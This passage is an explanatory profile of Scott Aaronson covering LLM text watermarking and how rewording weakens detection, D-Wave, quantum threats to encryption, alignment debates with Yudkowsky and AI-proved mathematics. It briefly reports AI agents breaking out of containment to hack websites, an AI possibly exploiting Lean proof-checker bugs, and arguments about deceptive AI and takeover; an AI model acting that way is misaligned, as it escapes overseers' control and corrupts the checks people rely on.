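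Short or formulaic passages are therefore hard to identify. Aaronson expects most computer code to contain enough free choices to be identified, such as variable names or whether to write a + b or b + a. One reader objected that automatic formatting and a project's existing conventions remove many of these choices.

The scheme's numbers depend only on the key and a few preceding tokens, so the same short phrase always produces the same numbers. Someone who collected many outputs might notice the repeated preferences for certain next tokens, a weakness that the calculation for a single token doesn't show. A user who asked the same question twice could also get the same answer, unless the software added fresh randomness. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir made watermarked output cryptographically indistinguishable from ordinary output to anyone without the key, which Aaronson considers a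 substantial improvement.

Changing a few words leaves most of the signal in place, but extensive rewording weakens it. Boaz Barak and co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can resist every attempt at removal. Aaronson finds the assumptions plausible, but two of his readers doubted one of them, that small changes to a text can reach all the other good versions of it.

### Why OpenAI held it back

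Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, had a working prototype of the watermark by November 2022. A few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal, and Aaronson hoped the company would include the watermark in future GPT releases.

OpenAI had still not released its tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing in August 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had debated the project for about two years and that the tool had been ready for about a year. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying, "It's just a matter of pressing a button". In a passage from the Journal's article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In a separate survey of ChatGPT users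 that month, 69 per cent expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't.

OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called its method highly accurate but said determined users could easily get around it. It also worried about stigmatising non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write, and about the total number of false positives across a very large volume of text. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only six human-written texts in a million would produce about 6,000 false accusations in a billion checks of human writing.

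Aaronson's own explanation is closer to the survey. He wrote in an August 2026 post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, that OpenAI's leadership mostly feared customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competitor. All of these reasons may have counted, but only the fear of losing customers to competitors goes away if every company has to watermark. He had hoped California would solve the problem by requiring watermarks, but the state's mandate covered audiovisual content and left out text.

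By May 2024, Leike and Sutskever, who had recruited Aaronson, had both resigned. OpenAI was splitting the Superalignment team, which they had led and he had belonged to, among its other teams. Aaronson wrote that he was sad to see them go and that Leike's departure had shocked him. His own leave was already due to end that summer, and he planned to spend the remaining months on AI safety, for example by moving the watermark towards deployment.

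He also defended his colleagues, writing that in two years he had never found "a smoke-filled room" where people laughed at anyone who took safety seriously. He acknowledged that he had dealt mostly with people who cared about safety, and thought it fair for outsiders to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives. As far as he knew, no agreement barred him from criticising the company, and as a temporary contractor he held no equity in it.

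### Google, Anthropic and the EU

Aaronson gave many talks about the scheme, including one at Anthropic, but never published a paper on it. By the time he sat down to write one, he felt the field had absorbed the idea and moved on.

Google DeepMind put a similar method, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini models and described it in *Nature* in 2024. To choose each token, SynthID-Text draws several candidates from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament among them, in which keyed pseudorandom scores decide each match.

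Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text and credits Aaronson's 2022 proposal as the origin of this type of method. The company adopted it to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which from 2 August required providers serving the EU to mark AI-generated content. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. By early December, its list of supported models included several older ones, some of which may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the default sampling settings.

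OpenAI began watermarking text in October 2026, also because of the EU rules. Its system, textGrain, covers eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and API customers worldwide can opt in (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). It is unclear whether textGrain uses the method Aaronson and Kirchner developed.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that the detector catches about 80 per cent of watermarked 200-token passages when set to a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At that setting, a lecturer who checked 500 human-written passages would expect about five false alarms. The article also reported that detection drops to 17 per cent after 25 per cent of the words are changed, so a negative result is poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

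### Does it make the writing worse?

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, responded furiously to Anthropic's announcement. In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a model should always choose the best word, without a watermark influencing the choice. His complaint would have some force against the method he described, which uses a secret key to sort words into "green" and "red" lists and makes the green ones more likely. Anthropic's method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of the randomness.

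Aaronson answered in the comments on his blog, calling Gruber an ignoramus on this subject. He argued that the watermark had no original text to damage, because only "a cloud of probabilities" existed until the software drew from it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same case at length. A model asked the same question again would give a different answer even without a watermark, but many people assume it has one true answer that a watermark must alter.

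In *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber accepted that models draw their words at random, but argued that this randomness is there to improve the prose, and that randomness introduced for another purpose must therefore make it at least slightly worse. He thought that if this were wrong, the companies would show examples to prove it.

The calculation for Aaronson's scheme answers the first point by showing that each token keeps its original probability, so the watermark is as likely to replace a worse word with a better one as the reverse. Two unmarked answers to the same question also differ, so a fair test has to compare averages rather than a pair of examples. Google did this with about 20 million Gemini responses. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates for watermarked and unmarked responses differed by 0.01 and 0.02 per cent, neither statistically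 significant. Gruber rightly objected that few readers would click thumbs-down over a slightly inferior word. Anthropic also cited a controlled study in which people compared watermarked and ordinary answers side by side and saw no difference in quality, but the mathematical argument is stronger than either test.

Gruber's other main objection is that even a watermark that doesn't harm quality is unacceptable if the company applies it without telling users and only the company can check for it. Aaronson also cares about who can check. Academic colleagues had been begging him for a way to tell whether students were using AI to cheat, and he complained that Google's restrictions on detection had limited SynthID's usefulness to them. (Mowshowitz, though, describes Google's detector as public.) In August 2026, Aaronson understood that Anthropic would let anyone test a text.

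Anthropic had promised a detection service for Claude's watermark "soon", but in early December its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still described the service as a private preview. Regulators, journalists, independent researchers, educational organisations and some businesses that need to check their own output can apply for access, so a university may qualify. Most people still have no way to test for the watermark, as *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) pointed out in November.

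## What has he argued in public about quantum computing and AI?

Aaronson has written the blog Shtetl-Optimized since 2005. In its masthead, he tells readers that "quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by just trying all solutions in parallel". He keeps this correction there because news stories and company announcements keep repeating the error. His posts include research news, explanations for non-specialists, politics and jokes. For nearly two decades almost anyone could comment, but since July 2024 he has treated comments as letters to him and published a selection.

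In December 2014, Aaronson caused a lasting controversy with a comment in a discussion of sexual harassment in science. He wrote that as a young man he had been terrified of harming women by showing interest in them, and he disputed that shy male nerds like him had been privileged. Critics accused him of overlooking what women in science face, while others defended him. He has said that the controversy was not why he left MIT.

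### D-Wave

Aaronson has had many occasions to repeat the correction because of claims about D-Wave, a company in British Columbia. In February 2007 D-Wave demonstrated a 16-qubit machine solving a Sudoku, and some press coverage suggested that such a device could solve NP-complete problems in a single step. The company's machines use quantum annealing. The user encodes a problem so that the best answer corresponds to the chip's lowest-energy state. The user then starts the qubits in a state that is easy to prepare and slowly changes the settings, in the hope that the chip ends up at or near the lowest energy. This process is not guaranteed to be fast, and on hard problems the settings may have to change exponentially slowly.

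Aaronson, who called himself "Chief D-Wave Skeptic", responded to each D-Wave announcement by asking whether the machine had beaten the best classical program or only a convenient one, and whether its lead grew with the size of the problem. In 2013 Catherine McGeoch, a computer scientist consulting for D-Wave, and Cong Wang reported that a 439-qubit model was about 3,600 times faster than a commercial optimisation package on one type of problem. Aaronson objected that the package was built for general use. A group including the physicist Matthias Troyer had written a specialised classical program that was faster than an earlier D-Wave chip on the problems the chip was designed for.

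D-Wave had a reasonable case on two points. Experiments found evidence of entanglement in its chips, and Aaronson accepted that the evidence for quantum behaviour had improved. When Troyer's group found no speedup on random problems in 2014, D-Wave replied that these were the wrong test. Helmut Katzgraber and colleagues, one of them at D-Wave, supported this objection by arguing that random problems on that chip's wiring were probably so easy for classical methods that they couldn't reveal a quantum advantage.

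Google then designed problems to suit the machine, with tall, thin energy barriers that a quantum system can tunnel through. In December 2015 its researchers reported that the chip solved them up to 100 million times faster than a single processor core running simulated annealing, a classical method that has to climb such barriers. Aaronson pointed out that another classical algorithm, by Alex Selby, solved the same problems faster than the chip by exploiting the layout of the chip's wiring. Google's team expected that algorithm to work less well on chips with denser wiring. By then D-Wave had largely settled the dispute over whether its chips were quantum, but whether they were faster than classical computers was still contested. In 2025 D-Wave claimed an advantage on a different task, simulating magnetic materials, and other groups disputed the claim with classical simulations of some of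 the same systems.

### When current encryption might fail

Aaronson had long avoided predicting when quantum computers would threaten encryption. In a September 2024 post, *Quantum Computing: Between Hope and Hype*, he told readers to worry about the threat now and have a plan. In November 2025 he called it a live possibility that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, in 2028. Factoring a very small number would count, but breaking a real encryption key takes a far larger machine.

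In April 2026, Aaronson relayed quantum hardware experts' forecast that a machine able to break current encryption could arrive around 2029, and he urged people to switch to quantum-resistant encryption now, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Aaronson Warns*. Aaronson is a theorist and doesn't build hardware, but his warning carries some weight because he had spent years challenging other people's optimism about quantum computing.

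In November, some of the main "post-quantum" systems meant to replace today's encryption came into question too, when an Anthropic AI found a quantum algorithm for RingLWE and ModuleLWE, the lattice problems they are based on. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson explained that the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning n raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of n, but that its constants seem to make it impractical even on a large quantum computer. Shor's algorithm would be practical on such a machine, so the case for leaving the older systems still holds.

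Five days earlier he had written that he was virtually certain the AI labs were holding back one or more cryptographic "bombshells", and that some algorithms found by AI would break systems in use. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) attributed much of the early talk of broken encryption to misreadings of this post. In *Every call* (2026), a satirical phone conversation with a financial newsletter, Aaronson clarified that he had specific information about a theoretical breakthrough that posed no imminent danger, and only rumours of anything worse. The rumours had some basis, since Mowshowitz reported that further unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the US National Security Agency to call for an immediate switch to post-quantum systems.

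### The book and the philosophy essay

*Quantum Computing Since Democritus* (2013), based on his Waterloo course, runs from logic and computability through cryptography and quantum mechanics to free will and time travel. Aaronson argues that limits on efficient computation bear on all these subjects, and that quantum mechanics is better understood as a theory of information and probability than of waves and particles.

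Aaronson derives quantum mechanics by changing one rule of probability theory. In ordinary probability, a system with N possible outcomes is described by N non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the allowed operations are the matrices that preserve those properties. He instead requires the squares of the numbers to add up to 1, so the numbers can be negative. The allowed operations are then rotations and reflections, the numbers are amplitudes, and their squares are the probabilities of the outcomes. Amplitudes for different routes to the same outcome can therefore cancel, as Aaronson's thesis illustrated with one qubit.

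The only matrices that preserve the sum of other powers, such as cubes or fourth powers (ignoring signs), are those that shuffle the entries and flip their signs, so nothing interesting can happen unless one rescales afterwards, as in his 2004 paper on altered physics. Complex numbers are needed if a system must be able to do any operation halfway. For example, flipping the sign of one of two amplitudes has determinant −1. A real matrix that did half of this would need a determinant whose square was −1, which is impossible, but a complex matrix can multiply that amplitude by i.

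The derivation shows why the rules fit together so tightly, but not why nature follows them, and it leaves out all the physics of particular particles and forces. Aaronson wrote the preface as a mock review of his own book, in which he worries that it is too technical for a popular book and too breezy for a textbook. Michael Nielsen, co-author of the standard textbook on quantum computing, called the book "a beautiful and highly original synthesis" in an endorsement for the publisher.

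In his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson applies the same outlook to older puzzles, such as what it means to know a number. The largest prime then known was 2^43,112,609 − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also specifies exactly one number, and a computer could in principle find it by testing candidates in turn, but nobody would say that this larger prime was known.

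Aaronson explains that people know a fast method for writing out the digits of the first prime, in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. No known method for the second provably finishes in polynomial time, because nobody can prove that the next prime is close enough. On this account, knowing a number means having an efficient way to produce it. A philosopher could reply that this describes a useful ability rather than knowledge, but a definition that ignores computing time has trouble distinguishing the two primes.

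In 2026 he received the Trevisan Award for exposition, named after the late complexity theorist Luca Trevisan.

### How GPT-3 changed his mind

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson rejected the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would soon transform human existence. He argued that progress in transport and energy had slowed, and that technology often failed to solve much more basic problems. Around that time he discussed AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Aaronson did not think the idea absurd, but he did not see how research on it could advance without experiments or well-defined mathematics.

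In a 2022 lecture on AI safety, Aaronson gave two reasons for changing his mind. When he studied AI around 2000, neural networks were an old idea with unimpressive results, and Kurzweil's claim that enough computing power would produce intelligence seemed to skip the hard part. But GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could converse and write on almost any subject, and it came largely from scaling up those old ideas. The second reason was that safety researchers now had a real system to test their ideas on.

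### Orthodox and Reform

In November 2022 Aaronson set out his position in *Reform AI Alignment*. He took the terms "Reform" and "Orthodox" from branches of Judaism, and called Yudkowsky and those who broadly agree with him "Orthodox." The descriptions of their views are Aaronson's.

| Issue | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the outcome | A few elite engineers over the next decade or two | AI along with war, climate and politics, which all affect one another |
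| The public | Most people can't grasp the problem, so outreach has limited value | Seeking broad public support is close to a moral duty |
| Main danger | A deceptive AI pursuing goals of its own | At least as much, people using powerful AI as a weapon, which will probably come first |
| Research on current systems | Of limited interest, since their dangers are trivial by comparison | One of the few ways to learn which safety ideas work |
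| Speed | An AI may turn from harmless to lethal within hours or days | A slow disaster that people see coming but fail to prevent |
| A "pivotal act" to stop others building dangerous AI | Probably necessary | May cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent |
| Mainstream science | Too slow to respond in time | An essential ally |
| Power of intelligence alone | Enough to commandeer whatever resources it needs | Limited without electricity, machinery and probably human allies |

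Yudkowsky had published strong replies to several of these points five months earlier, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argued that an AI too weak to overpower its makers may behave well because it has no better option, so tests on it show little about how an AI that could overpower them would behave. In his view, if the first dangerous system fails, nobody survives to learn from it. He argued for a pivotal act because even if one careful group builds a safe AI, a careless one may build an unsafe AI months later. Aaronson's worry about such acts is sound, but it leaves open how else to stop the careless group.

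The row about the public in Aaronson's table was soon out of date. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to advanced AI training in *Time* magazine in 2023, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), Aaronson gave about a 2 per cent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He also defined a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of existential catastrophe a person would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. For eight billion people, that risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and almost none of those people would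 have had a say in the decision.

One of Aaronson's reasons for relative calm about AI was that intelligence and decency seem to go together in humans, though very imperfectly. Yudkowsky's side answers that a mind can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that a pattern among humans, who share a biology and grow up among other humans, is poor evidence about machines. Language models learn from human writing, which gives Aaronson's comparison some force, but a model can learn to describe decency without decency becoming one of its goals.

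### AI-written mathematics

In September 2025, Aaronson and Freek Witteveen were studying QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, in which a prover called Merlin sends a quantum state as evidence and Arthur checks it with a quantum computer. According to *The QMA Singularity*, they showed that black-box methods cannot make Arthur's chance of rejecting good evidence smaller than doubly exponentially small. At one step they needed to limit how quickly the largest eigenvalue of a matrix could approach 1 as a parameter changed. GPT-5's first answer was wrong. Aaronson explained why, and after a few more rounds it suggested summing 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. The sum becomes very large when any eigenvalue nears 1, but it is a ratio of polynomials of limited degree, which limits how sharply it can rise. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Aaronson said that AI almost certainly couldn't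 write a whole research paper but could help an expert get unstuck.

That assessment lasted less than a year. By his May 2026 post *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, GPT-5.5 Pro had solved Paul Erdős's 1946 problem about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Another result settled a question that had been a favourite of Aaronson's since 1998: how far quantum computers can reduce the number of queries needed for yes-or-no problems defined on every input. The largest possible reduction is nearly a fourth power.

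When an AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November, Aaronson was satisfied to have been right and disappointed that humans had not proved it first. He thought they probably would have found a proof with more years. He was also tired, and wondered when anyone would have time to digest it all.

He has been impatient with people who deny that AI proofs are real. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), whose title mocks such sceptics, he discussed Anthropic's proof of the hypothesis, which came with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. He acknowledged that Lean has had bugs that let it accept proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit its remaining weaknesses. But he bet that the proof would stand, since no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without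 one had.

His confidence that P ≠ NP changed twice that autumn. He lowered it from 97 per cent to 95 after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis holds that 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability with three variables in each clause, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some fixed c above zero. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new algorithm's time as roughly 2 raised to a constant times n log log n/√(log n). This refutes the hypothesis because the fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, though it shrinks very slowly and, with natural logarithms, is still about 0.7 for a million variables. P ≠ NP requires only that no polynomial-time method exists, so the new algorithm doesn't disprove it, but it does show that 3-SAT is easier than experts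 had believed.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he wrote that he went back up to 96 per cent in November, after both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP concerns the permanent, the quantity behind boson sampling. Anthropic's proof shows that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n × n matrix must have size at least 2 raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which grows faster than any polynomial. The increase was small because ordinary computers can also manipulate individual bits, so the theorem does not carry over to P and NP.

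These percentages estimate how likely it is that P ≠ NP. Aaronson's view of how soon it will be proved changed much more. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had never expected a proof that it exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Earlier that month, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow had argued that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. But he admitted that in 2022 he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years, and he had given up predicting what it would prove next.

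### What he says about AI risk now

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalled that sceptical computer scientists, himself included, used to say there would be plenty of warning before an AI takeover. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and AI solved famous mathematical problems. Both had now happened, and he thought honest sceptics should keep their word. He wrote that the Singularity had already started, though "wildly unevenly distributed", and that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because someone needed him to.

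Aaronson also wrote that Yudkowsky had been right, and he himself wrong, about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in their lifetimes. This revises the part of his Reform position that placed AI among several connected dangers. He now expects the rest of people's lives to revolve mostly around AI and how well they direct its power. He still sees "enormous uncertainty" about what will follow, so he has not adopted the Orthodox forecast. The evidence he cites doesn't settle what will follow either. The slow disaster he described would produce early warnings, and Yudkowsky's argument concerns a later stage, when an AI is strong enough to win.

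Aaronson still rejects the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's theorem prevents computers from matching human thought, and still regards consciousness as a mystery that progress in AI has not solved. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), he wrote that AIs now outperform most humans at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. He credited the old idea that intelligence is largely prediction, and prediction largely compression. He also thought the success of language models had discredited an idea he had absorbed when young, that a machine would need built-in self-reference to think.
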